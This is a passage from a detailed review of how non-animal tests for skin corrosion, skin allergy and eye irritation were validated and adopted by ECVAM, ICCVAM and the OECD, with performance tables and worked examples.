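After ten seconds, a slow corrosive may have barely entered the barrier. The cells underneath are still alive, so the chemical is classified as non-corrosive. Skin² detected the equivalent of about 12 of the 27 corrosives, including some of the slower ones, but the exposure was too short for most of those. The short exposure also explains the perfect specificity, since a harmless chemical is very unlikely to kill many cells in ten seconds.

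According to the OECD's account, low sensitivity was to be expected from such a short exposure. If so, someone could have noticed the problem in 1994 by comparing the protocol with the rabbit test. The blind trial was still worth running because it showed how large the problem was on chemicals the producer had not chosen.

### A validated test that nobody could buy

The producer of Skin² stopped making it in October 1996, a month after the laboratories had received most of their samples. EPISKIN's producer also took it off the market in 1996–1997, for commercial reasons, so ECVAM had good evidence for a test that laboratories could no longer buy. A subsidiary of L'Oréal was selling EPISKIN again by 2002, but ECVAM could not have relied on its return.

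Its solution was the first catch-up validation. *The ECVAM prevalidation study on the use of EpiDerm for skin corrosivity testing* (Liebsch, Traue and colleagues, 2000) describes how the three laboratories that had tested Skin² turned to EpiDerm, a similar American skin model. The laboratories were the chemical company BASF, the contract laboratory Huntingdon Life Sciences and ZEBET, a German government centre. They adapted the protocol using 50 chemicals, chosen to overlap as little as possible with the 60 from the formal trial, and then ran a blind trial on 24 of those 60.

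The decision rule originally classified a chemical as corrosive if it took less than three minutes to reduce cell survival. The laboratories replaced this with a rule closer to EPISKIN's, under which a chemical was corrosive if survival after three minutes was below 50%. That still missed too many corrosives, so they added a one-hour exposure and also classified a chemical as corrosive if survival after one hour was below 15%. They also tried a four-hour exposure but dropped it because it did not improve the results.

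| Test and decision rule | Longest exposure | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin² | 10 seconds | 43% | 100% |
| EpiDerm, three-minute rule | 3 minutes | 72% | 100% |
| EpiDerm, final rule | 1 hour | 88% | 86% |
| EPISKIN | 4 hours | 83% | 80% |

These figures support the explanation for the failure of Skin². Tests with longer exposures detected more corrosives, up to a point, and gave more false alarms. The comparison is rough because the tissues differed and EpiDerm was tested on only 24 chemicals. The gap between the last two rows therefore means little. On the same 24 chemicals, EPISKIN's sensitivity was also 88%.

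The catch-up study needed 144 blind runs, compared with 540 for EPISKIN in the original trial, but it does not seem to have been much quicker. The OECD dates it to 1997–1999, while the original trial took about 16 months from the first samples to the final reports. ECVAM's committee endorsed EpiDerm in 2000.

### From European method to OECD guideline

In 2000 the European Union adopted the rat skin test and the human skin model test together as method B.40. EU law already prohibited animal experiments when a satisfactory alternative was reasonably available. According to *ECVAM's activities in validating alternative tests for skin corrosion and irritation*, the adoption therefore made non-animal methods mandatory for skin corrosion testing in the EU.

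Agreement at the OECD took longer. The organisation proposed a draft guideline in 1999, and member countries sent extensive comments in 2000. Their main objection was that the descriptions tied users to the exact set-ups from the validation studies, which was a problem for a test whose commercial materials had already become unavailable once. Experts met in Berlin in November 2001 and agreed on two separate guidelines with more general descriptions, plus extra conditions that a laboratory's version would have to meet. The national coordinators accepted both in June 2002, subject to further revision. The OECD adopted them in 2004 as Test Guideline 430 for rat skin and Test Guideline 431 for human skin models, according to Kandárová and Letašiová (2011), in *Alternative methods in toxicology*. That was six years after ECVAM endorsed the first two tests and about 11 years after the prevalidation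 study began.

ICCVAM disagreed with the general approach. It argued in 2002 that a laboratory could follow a general description and still get wrong results, so it recommended only the specific protocols that ECVAM had validated. Performance standards were a way to reconcile the two positions. Guideline 431 listed 12 reference chemicals for new skin models, six corrosive (including 10% sulphuric acid) and six not (including eugenol, the main component of clove oil). In 2004, at the request of the Environmental Protection Agency, ICCVAM set a higher minimum of 24 chemicals, also half corrosive, drawn from ECVAM's 60.

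The extra chemicals make it less likely that a flawed model will identify every corrosive by chance. If a new skin model misses 20% of corrosives in general, and its errors are independent, it would get all six corrosives on the shorter list right 26% of the time (0.8⁶), but all 12 on the longer list only 7% of the time (0.8¹²). Later developers did use this route. ECVAM's committee endorsed two more skin models for corrosion, SkinEthic in 2006 and EST-1000 in 2009, and both came under the existing guideline.

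### One set of results, two regulatory decisions

ECVAM had endorsed the tests as replacements for tests on rabbits. ICCVAM reviewed the same studies but recommended the tests only as screens. Under this recommendation, a regulator could accept a positive result without further testing, but a negative result required a test on at least one rabbit. ICCVAM did not convene a new peer review panel, because ECVAM's committee had already assessed the evidence, but it published a proposal in September 2001 and invited comments.

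Of the 21 responses, 17 opposed this. ICCVAM kept its position because the tests missed between 12% and 17% of corrosives, and a missed corrosive would go on sale without a warning. Regulators also often assume that a chemical that corrodes skin will damage eyes, so one error could remove two warnings. Nearly all authorities that asked for corrosion data also wanted to know whether a non-corrosive chemical was an irritant. No validated non-animal test for irritation existed, so a chemical that tested as non-corrosive would be tested on rabbits anyway, and the first rabbit would probably reveal a corrosive that the earlier test had missed.

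This is a reasonable argument for 2002, and a further ECVAM study gives it some support. The study combined laboratory results for the 60 chemicals from the formal trial with pH measurements and predictions from chemical structure. Together these identified every corrosive, though a procedure that relies on a positive result from any one of several methods will also tend to flag more harmless chemicals. But the argument depends on a later rabbit test. In 2010 the OECD adopted Test Guideline 439, which uses human skin models to test for irritation, and a chemical could then pass both tests without an animal test to detect corrosives the first had missed. ICCVAM had foreseen this, and said that someone would need to evaluate how well such a combination detected missed corrosives.

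### What happened to Corrositex

The managers of ECVAM's formal trial found that Corrositex worked for too limited a range of chemicals and did not predict corrosion well enough. Its producer, InVitro International, submitted it to ICCVAM in May 1998, the year ECVAM published those results. An independent panel met in January 1999, and ICCVAM published *Corrositex®* (1999) that June.

The American review used a larger dataset of 163 chemicals. Corrositex correctly identified 76 of 89 corrosives (85%) and 52 of 74 non-corrosives (70%), so it was about as sensitive as EPISKIN but gave more false alarms. The panel therefore recommended limiting its use. According to the summary *Corrositex® Assay*, the panel considered the test good enough on its own for acids, bases and acid derivatives in some settings, such as compliance with the Department of Transportation's rules. For other chemicals and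 purposes, the panel recommended it only as one step in a series of tests.

American agencies accepted the recommendation. In Europe, ECVAM's committee endorsed Corrositex in 2000, but method B.40 covered only the rat skin and human skin model tests. The OECD adopted Test Guideline 435 for membrane tests of this type in 2006. Under it, laboratories may use these tests to sort corrosives into all three packing groups, which Skin² had failed to do. In the ECVAM studies, EPISKIN could only separate group I from the other two, and EpiDerm could not make that distinction.

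## Skin allergy tests: from guinea pigs to mice to cell tests

Corrosive damage appears within hours, but a skin allergy develops only after a first contact that usually leaves no visible sign. Regulators relied on guinea pig tests to detect skin allergens until the late 1990s, then also accepted a test on mice. Since 2021, they have also been able to use an international guideline to identify allergens without new animal tests.

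Skin sensitisation is the process by which a person becomes allergic to a substance that touches the skin. It has two phases. During induction, immune cells in the skin pick up the substance and carry it to the nearest lymph nodes, where they present it to T cells, a type of white blood cell. The T cells that recognise the substance multiply, but the person notices nothing. During elicitation, the substance touches the skin again, and the enlarged population of T cells reacts quickly, making the skin red and swollen. This rash is called allergic contact dermatitis. Common causes include nickel and ammonium thioglycolate, which hairdressers use to perm hair.

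### The guinea pig tests

Tests on guinea pigs reproduce both phases. Gerberick, Kimber and Basketter describe the two main versions in *The Local Lymph Node Assay ICCVAM Test Method Submission*. In the maximisation test, a technician induces the allergy by giving each animal six injections in the shoulder, using an adjuvant (a mixture that strengthens the immune response). About a week later, the technician tapes a patch of the chemical over the injection site for 48 hours. After roughly two more weeks, the animals get a 24-hour patch on the flank, and the technician scores skin redness one and two days after removing it. European guidelines classed a chemical as an allergen if at least 30% of the animals reacted.

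The Buehler test uses patches, without injections or adjuvant. Twenty animals wear a six-hour patch once a week for three weeks, rest for two weeks and then receive a final patch on fresh skin. Ten control animals receive only the final patch. The European threshold for this test was 15%.

In both tests, someone judges redness by eye. A coloured chemical can stain the skin and hide the reaction, and an irritant can redden the skin of an animal that is not allergic to it. Gerberick and his co-authors add that laboratories reproduced each other's guinea pig results rather poorly, even when they knew which chemicals they were testing. The three worked for Procter & Gamble, Zeneca and Unilever and were asking regulators to accept a competing test, so they had a reason to stress these problems.

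### Counting dividing cells in mice

The competing test was the local lymph node assay (LLNA), which Ian Kimber and two colleagues first described in 1986. It covers only the induction phase. T cells have to multiply before an allergy can develop, so a laboratory can look for that multiplication without provoking a rash.

A technician puts 25 microlitres of the chemical on each ear of four or five mice, once a day for three days, then waits two days. On the sixth day, the technician injects radioactive thymidine into a tail vein. Thymidine is a building block of DNA, so dividing cells take it up. Five hours later, the technician kills the mice, removes the lymph nodes that drain the ears and measures their radioactivity. Other groups of mice receive different concentrations, and a control group receives only the liquid used to dissolve the chemical.

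The result is a stimulation index:

stimulation index = average radioactivity in treated mice ÷ average radioactivity in control mice

A chemical is classed as an allergen if the index reaches 3 at any concentration. Suppose the control mice average 400 counts per minute, and mice treated with a 5% solution average 1,000. The index is 2.5, a negative result. If mice treated with a 10% solution average 1,520, the index is 3.8, and the chemical is classed as an allergen. The laboratory can also estimate the concentration at which the index would be 3, known as the EC3. In this example, a straight line between the two points gives an EC3 of 6.9%. A strong allergen reaches 3 at a much lower concentration than a weak one, so the EC3 provides a measure of potency, which the guinea pig tests lacked.

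The developers chose the cut-off of 3 empirically rather than deriving it from immunological theory. According to Gerberick and colleagues, they chose it because it seemed to separate known allergens from harmless chemicals. After the developers settled on it in 1990, laboratories tested more than a hundred further chemicals, so the evidence for it includes chemicals that were not used to choose it.

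ICCVAM's support office later tried four alternatives to the cut-off of 3. Against guinea pig results for 105 chemicals, 3 did best, with 83% agreement, but 3.5 and 4 each matched only one fewer chemical. Against human data for 60 chemicals, 2.5 got 42 right and 3 got 39. Neither comparison gives much reason to prefer one of these values to another. A lower cut-off catches a few more allergens but raises a few more false alarms, and 3 was a reasonable compromise.

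### Accepting only the positives

The first evaluations of the LLNA in its modern form were published in 1989. Four British laboratories then ran three trials, the last published in 1992. By then regulators had to decide how to treat a promising test that was still being studied.

When the OECD revised its guinea pig guideline in the early 1990s, it included the LLNA as a screening test, and the European Commission did the same. A positive LLNA result was enough to require an allergy warning on the chemical, but after a negative result the company still had to run a guinea pig test. A decade later, ICCVAM recommended a similar rule for skin corrosion tests.

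Under the interim rule, a chemical avoided the warning only if it tested negative in both mice and guinea pigs, so adding the LLNA could not cause regulators to miss an allergen that guinea pig tests would have caught. A false positive could lead to an unnecessary warning, but the company bore most of that cost. Of the 126 chemicals for which ICCVAM later had both kinds of result, guinea pig tests used alone flagged 93, the LLNA used alone flagged 87, and the interim rule would have flagged 99.

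The number of animals the interim rule saved depended on how many chemicals tested negative in mice. The developers estimated that an LLNA needs about half as many animals as a guinea pig test. If the LLNA counts as 1 unit and the guinea pig test as 2, and a share *q* of chemicals test negative in mice, the rule needs an average of 1 + 2*q* units per chemical, compared with 2 for guinea pigs alone. It therefore saves animals only when *q* is below one half. Among ICCVAM's 126 chemicals, 31% were negative in the LLNA, so the rule would have saved about a fifth of the animals. But a company with 80% negatives would have used 30% more animals than if it had gone straight to guinea pigs.

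A company with mostly harmless products therefore had little reason to use the new test. But the rule let regulators benefit from the LLNA about ten years before they fully trusted it, and it gave laboratories practice. By the time of the ICCVAM submission, more than 25 laboratories were running the assay, according to its developers' estimate.

### ICCVAM's first peer review

Gerberick, Kimber and Basketter proposed the LLNA to ICCVAM in 1997 as a full replacement for the guinea pig tests, and the committee received their submission in January 1998. NICEATM describes the LLNA as the first method to go through the ICCVAM process with a panel of peer reviewers. The panel's 14 members, from industry, universities and government, met in public on 17 September 1998 in Gaithersburg, Maryland. Their report, ICCVAM's *The Murine Local Lymph Node Assay*, appeared in February 1999.

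The review was largely retrospective. The panel compared LLNA data on 209 chemicals, mostly from published studies, with any other available results. The developers had initially supplied only a table marking each result positive or negative. This was too little to evaluate, so NICEATM and the panel got the measurements from the literature. They found one chemical listed twice under different names and four positive results they could not confirm. After these and other corrections, agreement between the LLNA and guinea pig tests fell from 88% to 86% (108 of 126 chemicals).

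The panel treated human data as the better standard, because an 86% match between two tests does not show which one is wrong in the other 14% of cases. Some of these data came from experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to sensitise volunteers. In the human maximisation test, 25 people wore a 48-hour patch five times over two weeks, often on skin that the researchers had irritated first. The panel also counted chemicals that dermatologists use to diagnose allergies in patients. The LLNA matched the human classification for 53 of 74 chemicals, or 72%. For the 57 chemicals that also had data from the two standard guinea pig tests, the mouse and guinea pig results each matched it for 41, which is also 72%.

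This was good evidence that the LLNA was no worse than the tests it would replace, but poor evidence of how accurate any of them were, because 68 of the 74 chemicals were human allergens. A test that labelled every chemical an allergen would have been right 92% of the time. With only six non-allergens, the panel could say almost nothing about false alarms. It also had not checked how often each of the diagnostic chemicals causes an allergy, and acknowledged that a few might do so only rarely, so some of the apparent misses may have been chemicals that hardly anyone reacts to.

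The evidence on reliability was mixed. Five laboratories obtained very similar EC3 values for one moderate allergen, from 7.0% to 8.4%. For sodium lauryl sulphate, a detergent that irritates skin but is not considered an allergen, the values ranged from 1.5% to 17.1%, all of them false positives. The panel found only one study in which laboratories had worked with coded samples. Four laboratories tested 25 chemicals, 20 of them coded, and agreed on 14 of the coded ones. This 70% agreement was below the 80% target that later became customary, though the study took place before the developers had published a definitive protocol. The panel knew of other blind data, but the owners considered them proprietary and did not release them.

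The LLNA failed to detect nickel salts, although nickel is a well-known allergen. The test's developers called this failure "as unsurprising as it is unimportant", since people already know which metals cause allergies and nobody is inventing new metals. The panel rejected that argument because chemists invent new compounds that contain metals, particularly as petroleum additives.

The panel nevertheless unanimously recommended the LLNA as a stand-alone test, with changes to the protocol. It said laboratories should use only female mice of one strain, include a known allergen in every study, and analyse each mouse separately. Many earlier studies had pooled the lymph nodes from each group, which made statistical testing impossible. It also wanted laboratories to consider statistical significance and the pattern across doses, whereas the developers had used only the cut-off of 3.

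American agencies accepted the LLNA in October 1999, and the OECD adopted it as Test Guideline 429 in April 2002, 13 years after the first evaluations. A negative LLNA result no longer required a follow-up test in guinea pigs. The panel judged the LLNA by whether it did at least as well as the tests already in use, and said it knew of no equally rigorous evaluation of the guinea pig tests.

### Five tests without animals

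The LLNA still kills mice. To replace it, toxicologists divided sensitisation into steps and looked for a laboratory test for each one. The OECD recognises four "key events":

1. the chemical binds to proteins in the skin;
2. keratinocytes, the main cells of the outer skin, respond with inflammation and changes in gene activity;
3. dendritic cells, the immune cells that carry the substance to the lymph nodes, become active;
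4. T cells multiply.

The LLNA measures the fourth event, and the newer tests each measure one of the first three. The table gives the publication years that Kojima lists. The OECD revises these guidelines often, so the years for the last two tests may be those of a revision.

| Test | Key event | What the laboratory measures | OECD publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPRA | 1 | How much of two short protein fragments the chemical uses up | 2015 |
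| KeratinoSens | 2 | Light from skin cells with an added gene that responds to allergens | 2015 |
| h-CLAT | 3 | Two marker proteins on the surface of human immune-type cells | 2016 |
| U-SENS | 3 | Activation of a different human cell line, U937 | 2018 |
| kDPRA | 1 | How fast the chemical reacts with a protein fragment | 2022 |

In the direct peptide reactivity assay (DPRA), which uses no cells, a technician mixes the chemical with two peptides (short chains of amino acids) and measures how much of each remains unreacted. The result is positive if, on average, more than 6.38% has disappeared. Public and private sponsors shared the cost of validating the test, as they did for h-CLAT and U-SENS.

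KeratinoSens uses skin cells engineered to carry the gene for luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow. Many allergens activate a defence pathway in skin cells, and in these cells the same pathway switches on the luciferase gene. The test is positive if the treated cells produce more than 1.5 times as much luciferase as untreated cells and at least 70% of them survive. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the ring trial ran from mid-2009 to early 2010. The OECD adopted the method in 2015, around five years after the trial ended.

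The Japanese companies Kao and Shiseido developed the human cell line activation test, h-CLAT. It measures CD86 and CD54, two proteins that appear in larger amounts on activated dendritic cells. The result is positive if CD86 increases at least 1.5-fold or CD54 at least doubles. Agreement between laboratories was below target in the early trials, so the organisers changed the protocol and ran more trials. The OECD published h-CLAT a year after the first two tests.

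U-SENS had problems earlier, when other laboratories tried to run it. The organisers stopped the validation, developed a new protocol and started again, and the method was eventually approved. Two other candidates were abandoned. Both tested for interleukin-18, a signalling protein that skin cells release. The version using a single layer of cells gave poorly reproducible results in prevalidation, and its sponsors took it no further. The version using reconstructed skin had low sensitivity and trouble meeting its acceptance criteria, and work on it ended after a preliminary submission to ECVAM.

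The kDPRA, a kinetic version of the DPRA, measures the speed of the reaction, which helps separate strong allergens from weaker ones. Validation and formal adoption together took only three years. Private sponsors paid for the validation, and it probably helped that the underlying chemistry had already been validated once. Jacobs and colleagues regard conflicts of interest as the main challenge in privately funded validations.

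### Why none of them could stand alone

By 2016, EURL ECVAM (formerly ECVAM) had validated or reviewed the DPRA, KeratinoSens and h-CLAT, and all three had become OECD guidelines. A company still could not use any of them alone to show that a chemical was safe. Under the OECD's *Test Guideline No. 442C*, which covers the DPRA, laboratories should combine its results with evidence on other key events.

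One reason is biological. Protein binding must happen before most allergies can develop, but it does not guarantee the later steps. Some chemicals bind only after air or enzymes in the skin turn them into something more reactive. A tube of peptides contains no enzymes, and most cell tests have few. The OECD's *Supporting document to Test Guideline 497 on Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation* (2026) lists 29 such chemicals, all allergens in the LLNA. Excluding unclear results, the DPRA missed 7 of 26 and KeratinoSens missed 9 of 27, while h-CLAT missed only 1 of 23.

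Each test was also wrong too often when used alone. An expert group compared the tests' results with LLNA results for up to 168 chemicals and with human results for up to 66. The first four rows of this table include all results, even those close to a cut-off.

| Method | Sensitivity, against LLNA | Specificity, against LLNA | Sensitivity, against human data | Specificity, against human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
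| DPRA | 70% | 85% | 82% | 82% |
| KeratinoSens | 71% | 70% | 71% | 82% |
| h-CLAT | 81% | 67% | 87% | 55% |
| Two out of three, all results | 74% | 85% | 83% | 82% |
| Two out of three, clear results only | 82% | 85% | 89% | 88% |
| LLNA | – | – | 94% | 22% |

The DPRA alone wrongly cleared 30% of the chemicals that the LLNA flagged, a serious error rate for a company that wants to sell a face cream without an allergy warning.

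### Two out of three

A defined approach is a fixed combination of tests or models with a set rule for reaching one conclusion, so two people with the same data always get the same answer. In 2012 researchers published a simple one for skin allergy. The laboratory runs up to three tests (the DPRA, KeratinoSens and h-CLAT) and takes the majority result, so it can skip the third test if the first two agree.

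The OECD took up this rule after a special meeting of its national coordinators in December 2017. An expert group began work early in 2018, and the OECD adopted Guideline 497, *Defined Approaches for Skin Sensitisation*, on 9 June 2021. Before then, regulators could consider the same three results together, but each could weigh them differently. Mutual Acceptance of Data covers conclusions reached under the guideline.

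Majority voting treats a result just above a cut-off the same as one far above it. German and Swiss experts and an industry group therefore used data from the original validation studies to calculate a borderline range for each test. The ranges are 4.95% to 8.32% for average peptide loss in the DPRA and 1.35-fold to 1.67-fold for KeratinoSens. In h-CLAT, they are 122% to 184% of the control level for CD86 and 157% to 255% for CD54.

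In the DPRA, an imaginary fragrance ingredient depletes the peptides by 12% on average. That is above the 6.38% cut-off and outside the borderline range, so the result is clearly positive. In KeratinoSens, luciferase rises only 1.2-fold, which is clearly negative. The two tests disagree, so the laboratory runs h-CLAT. CD86 rises to 210% of the control level in repeated runs, which is clearly positive. Two of the three tests are positive, so the ingredient counts as a skin sensitiser.

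If CD86 had reached only 160% and CD54 had not changed, the result would be above the 150% cut-off but inside the borderline range. The laboratory would then have one clear positive, one clear negative and one uncertain result, so the rule would give no conclusion. The company would have to bring in other evidence, such as data on similar chemicals. The guideline lets a regulator count a borderline positive as positive where the purpose justifies it, but has no such option for borderline negatives. The old interim rule for the LLNA also allowed leniency only in favour of a warning.

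The guideline also contains a scoring system for regulators who need to know how strong an allergen is. The DPRA and h-CLAT results are each given 0 to 3 points, depending on the size of the effect or the concentration needed to produce it. A positive computer prediction from the chemical's structure adds 1 point. A total of 6 or 7 means a strong allergen, 2 to 5 a weaker one, and 0 or 1 no classification. If h-CLAT had turned positive at 100 micrograms per millilitre, the fragrance ingredient would get 1 point from the DPRA and 2 from h-CLAT. A positive computer prediction would bring the total to 4, making it a weaker allergen.

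In the published version of this system, a chemical needed all 7 points to be classed as a strong allergen. The expert group lowered the threshold to 6 because that identified strong allergens better. It also asked for a second version that used the OECD's prediction software, since the first relied on a commercial program, Derek Nexus. The accuracy figures for potency may be slightly too high if the group judged the new threshold on the same chemicals used to calculate them.

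### How much the combination improves on its parts

If three tests make independent mistakes, majority voting should remove many of them. Write *a*, *b* and *c* for the sensitivities of the three tests. The chance that at least two of them flag an allergen is

*abc* + *ab*(1 − *c*) + *ac*(1 − *b*) + *bc*(1 − *a*).

With the sensitivities against the LLNA from the table (0.70, 0.71 and 0.81), this comes to 83%, but the actual figure, with every result included, was 74%. The same calculation for specificity predicts 84%, close to the observed 85%. So the tests' false alarms look roughly independent, but the tests tend to miss the same allergens, and a vote cannot correct an error that at least two of them share. Among the 29 chemicals that need activation, for example, h-CLAT was nearly always right, but the other two tests could outvote it. The combination missed 4 of the 23 chemicals on which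 it reached a conclusion.

The vote is hardly better than the DPRA alone when all results are counted. Most of the improvement comes from the borderline ranges, which remove the least certain cases but leave 34 of the 168 chemicals (20%) without a conclusion. Of the 135 allergens in the LLNA data, the combination flagged 89, cleared 19 and left 27 undecided. The reported sensitivity of 82% is 89 out of the 108 it decided. That figure fairly describes the conclusions it reaches, but a company planning its tests can also expect about one chemical in five to need more work.

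Some of the shared misses may be errors by the mouse test. Sensitivity against the LLNA dropped sharply for chemicals that dissolve much better in fat than in water. Denmark suggested that such chemicals dissolve too poorly in the test liquid to reach the cells. Other experts pointed out that most of the missed chemicals had poisoned the cells, and so must have reached them. They also found that the LLNA's false positives, judged against human data, were concentrated among these highly fat-soluble chemicals. Their argument is plausible, but the human data included only 12 such chemicals, six allergenic and six not, too few to settle the matter. The OECD cautiously decided that a negative h-CLAT result for a highly fat-soluble chemical does not count towards a conclusion.

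### Against human data

The comparison with human results is the most interesting, since the tests are meant to protect people. The two-out-of-three rule gave a conclusive result for 55 chemicals and classified 49 of them correctly (89%), including 42 of 47 allergens and 7 of 8 harmless chemicals. The LLNA classified 46 of 56 correctly (82%), including 44 of 47 allergens but only 2 of 9 harmless chemicals.

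On these numbers, the cell tests miss slightly more allergens than the mouse test and give far fewer false alarms. The difference in missed allergens is two chemicals, which chance could easily explain. The difference in false alarms is larger, but it rests on only eight or nine harmless chemicals per method. The 95% confidence interval for specificity runs from about 47% to nearly 100% for the combination, and from 3% to 60% for the LLNA. The combination therefore seems about as accurate as the mouse test and may be better. The scoring systems performed more like the LLNA, catching 93% or 94% of human allergens but clearing only 4 of 9 harmless chemicals.

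The LLNA's sensitivity against human data was 72% in ICCVAM's review and 94% in the Guideline 497 evaluation because the reference data differed. For Guideline 497, experts left out the diagnostic chemicals that ICCVAM had included and relied on experiments with volunteers. They collected 2,277 results from more than 1,700 publications, some from the 1950s, and scored each for quality. About 73% of the usable results did not clearly show whether a chemical was an allergen, mainly because researchers had usually tried only one dose. If nobody reacts to a low dose, a higher one might still cause an allergy. The group could classify only 66 of its 196 chemicals from human data, 55 as allergens and 11 as non-allergens.

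Early results on new chemicals are less encouraging. In Lhasa Limited's *Generation of novel in chemico in vitro skin sensitisation data* (2023), several defined approaches agreed with the LLNA on 75% to 83% of newly tested chemicals but with human data on only 37% to 67%. This suggests that accuracy on a carefully selected reference set may not carry over fully to other chemicals. The results do not overturn the OECD's figures, because they were preliminary, the set was small, and Lhasa sells the Derek Nexus software.

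### Use and later changes

The European Chemicals Agency accepts the guideline as a replacement for the LLNA when it gives a conclusion on both allergy and potency, according to the trade publisher Teknoscienze. REACH requires companies to assess how strong an allergen is, and the two-out-of-three rule does not show this. A company whose chemical tests positive therefore also needs the scoring system or some other evidence.

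The OECD replaced the guideline's 2021 text in July 2023, and in 2025 it approved additional tests for use in both the voting and scoring approaches. Until then, a laboratory could substitute a similar validated test for one of the named tests only after the developer had shown that the combination still worked with the new test.

The 2025 revision also introduced a statistical model called SARA-ICE, and a 2026 revision added a regression model proposed by Switzerland. Both estimate a point of departure, the dose from which assessors calculate a safe level of exposure. A cosmetics company needs this dose to decide how much of a known allergen it can put in a product, and neither the vote nor the score can provide it.

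## Eye irritation tests: validating against an unreliable standard

Experts could check the skin allergy tests against results from human volunteers as well as mice. For eye irritation, they relied almost entirely on a rabbit test that often gave different results when repeated. Toxicologists began looking for a replacement in the early 1980s, but the OECD did not adopt the first two alternatives until 2009, and each could replace the rabbit test only in part.

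### The Draize test

John Draize and two colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration published the rabbit eye test in 1944. *The Isolated Chicken Eye test to replace the Draize test in rabbits* (Prinsen, Hendriksen and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure. A technician pulls out a rabbit's lower eyelid, puts 0.1 ml of a liquid or about 0.1 g of a powder into the pouch behind it, and holds the lids together for a second. The other eye serves as a control. The technician examines the treated eye after 1, 24, 48 and 72 hours, and then at intervals for up to three weeks to see whether it heals.

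At each examination the technician gives four scores by eye: 0 to 4 for cloudiness of the cornea, 0 to 2 for damage to the iris, 0 to 3 for redness of the conjunctiva (the membrane lining the eyelids), and 0 to 4 for swelling. For redness, the technician has to distinguish a "deeper crimson red", which scores 2, from a "diffuse beefy red", which scores 3.

The United Nations system turns the scores into a hazard category:

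- **Category 1 (serious eye damage):** the cornea or iris is very badly damaged, or at least one rabbit has not fully recovered after 21 days.
- **Category 2 (eye irritation):** every effect heals within 21 days, but in at least two of three rabbits the average score over the first three days reaches 1 for the cornea or iris, or 2 for redness or swelling. Authorities may split this into 2A and a milder 2B, in which the eye heals within seven days.
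- **No category:** the effects are too weak for a label.

Small differences in judgment can change a chemical's category. Suppose a chemical slightly clouds the cornea in two of three rabbits, and both rabbits score 1 on all three days. Each averages 1.0, so the chemical belongs in Category 2. If the technician instead gives one rabbit a 0 on the third day, its average drops to 0.67, and the chemical needs no label unless another score is high enough.

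The test became a public controversy in April 1980, when the activist Henry Spira took out a full-page newspaper advertisement accusing the cosmetics company Revlon of blinding rabbits. Within a year Revlon had given $750,000 for research into alternatives, and other cosmetics companies followed.

### The failed studies of the 1990s

In 1992 the European Commission and the British Home Office commissioned a large validation study, published in 1995 and summarised in *Eye Irritation Testing* (Balls, Berg and colleagues, 1999). The organisers wanted to know whether any of nine methods could replace the rabbit test for severe irritants, or for every level of irritation. Thirty-seven laboratories tested 60 coded chemicals. Four methods used cells, three used eyes or corneas taken from rabbits, chickens and cows, and one used the membrane of a fertilised hen's egg. The ninth, EYTEX, measured how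 cloudy a chemical made a protein solution.

The validation study took the rabbit results from an existing database and reduced each chemical's results to one number, the modified maximum average score, which runs from 0 to 110. It then calculated how closely each new test's results correlated with that score.

The tests were fairly reliable, in that laboratories running the same test generally agreed with each other, but the tests predicted the rabbit scores badly. Correlations were typically below 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect match, and Prinsen and colleagues put the highest overall figures at 0.34 to 0.55. The margin of error on a predicted score was often more than 40 points in either direction. A substance predicted to score 50 could therefore have a true score of 10, which made it a non-irritant (below 25), or 90, which made it a severe irritant (above 59).

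The tests did better on surfactants, the active ingredients of soaps and detergents, with some correlations above 0.8. However, the 12 surfactant samples were six surfactants at different concentrations, so the correlations may partly reflect dilution.

Five other large programmes also failed to find a full replacement. The table draws on Balls and colleagues and on a Danish government review, *Alternatives to animal experiments for eye irritation*.

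| Programme | Tests | Substances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German government, 1988–1994 | 2 | 200 | The two tests combined missed 29% of severe irritants and wrongly flagged 22% of other chemicals |
| US cosmetics industry, 1990–1996 | about 24 | 53 | Several tests did well on surfactant products, none on oil–water emulsions |
| US regulators, 1991–1994 | 29 | existing data | No test or combination could replace rabbits |
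| Japanese health ministry and industry, 1991–1996 | 12 | 38 | Six tests had correlations above 0.7, but none suited every substance |
| European cosmetics industry, 1993–1997 | 10 | 55 | No test was valid across the full range of irritation |

The European cosmetics study tried to correct a weakness of the 1995 study by specifying every prediction model before testing began. Its best performer was a version of Skin², the discontinued tissue model from the corrosion trial. In one laboratory every result fell within the limits its developers had predicted, but in another laboratory seven results fell outside them. While the German team was working, the EU changed its definition of a severe irritant to include any chemical whose effects lasted 21 days, and the team's existing prediction models no longer worked well enough.

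### Why the tests failed

Some of the tests were themselves poor. In the Japanese study, one laboratory produced new rabbit data for all the substances. EYTEX results correlated with these data at only about 0.3, while six other methods exceeded 0.7, so unreliable rabbit data cannot be the main reason EYTEX did badly. Many cell tests also worked poorly on substances that do not dissolve in water, and Prinsen and colleagues report that one of the nine methods in the 1995 study could be used on fewer than half of all substances.

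The choice of chemicals made the task harder. A powder can stay trapped under a rabbit's eyelid for up to 24 hours, scratching the eye as well as poisoning it. Sodium perborate, a bleaching agent in the 1995 study, caused only slight or moderate clouding after an hour, but two rabbits had completely opaque corneas on day 21. Several laboratory tests rated it as mild. Four other solids showed a similar mismatch. Balls and colleagues argue that such long exposure does not resemble a human accident, so it is doubtful that a good test for people should reproduce the rabbit result.

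The goals were also too ambitious. The organisers expected single tests to match one score across very different chemicals, although regulators don't use that score to classify chemicals. In 1999, Prinsen compared the score with the regulatory categories and found that it put 15 of the study's chemicals, a quarter of the set, in the wrong category. Eight severe irritants, for example, scored below 59 because their damage was moderate but permanent. A test that predicted the score perfectly would have misclassified the same 15. A later analysis of the 1995 data found that combinations of tests explained more of the variation in rabbit scores than any single test did.

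Many toxicologists mostly blame the reference data from rabbits, which they say varied so much that no test could have matched them. This claim can be checked because laboratories have often tested the same chemical more than once.

### How often one rabbit study agrees with another

*Analysis of Draize Eye Irritation Testing and its Prediction* (Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues, 2016) is the largest analysis, and uses safety data that companies filed under REACH between 2008 and 2014. It covers 9,782 entries for Draize studies on 3,420 substances, 491 of which had at least two studies with a clear hazard category. For those 491, it calculates how likely each result was in a repeat study, given the result of an earlier one.

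| Earlier result | Repeat: Category 1 | Repeat: 2A | Repeat: 2B | Repeat: no category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 (46 substances) | 73% | 16.1% | 0.4% | 10.4% |
| Category 2A (138) | 4.2% | 32.9% | 3.5% | 59.4% |
| Category 2B (86) | 0.2% | 4.0% | 15.5% | 80.2% |
| No category (400) | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 93.9% |

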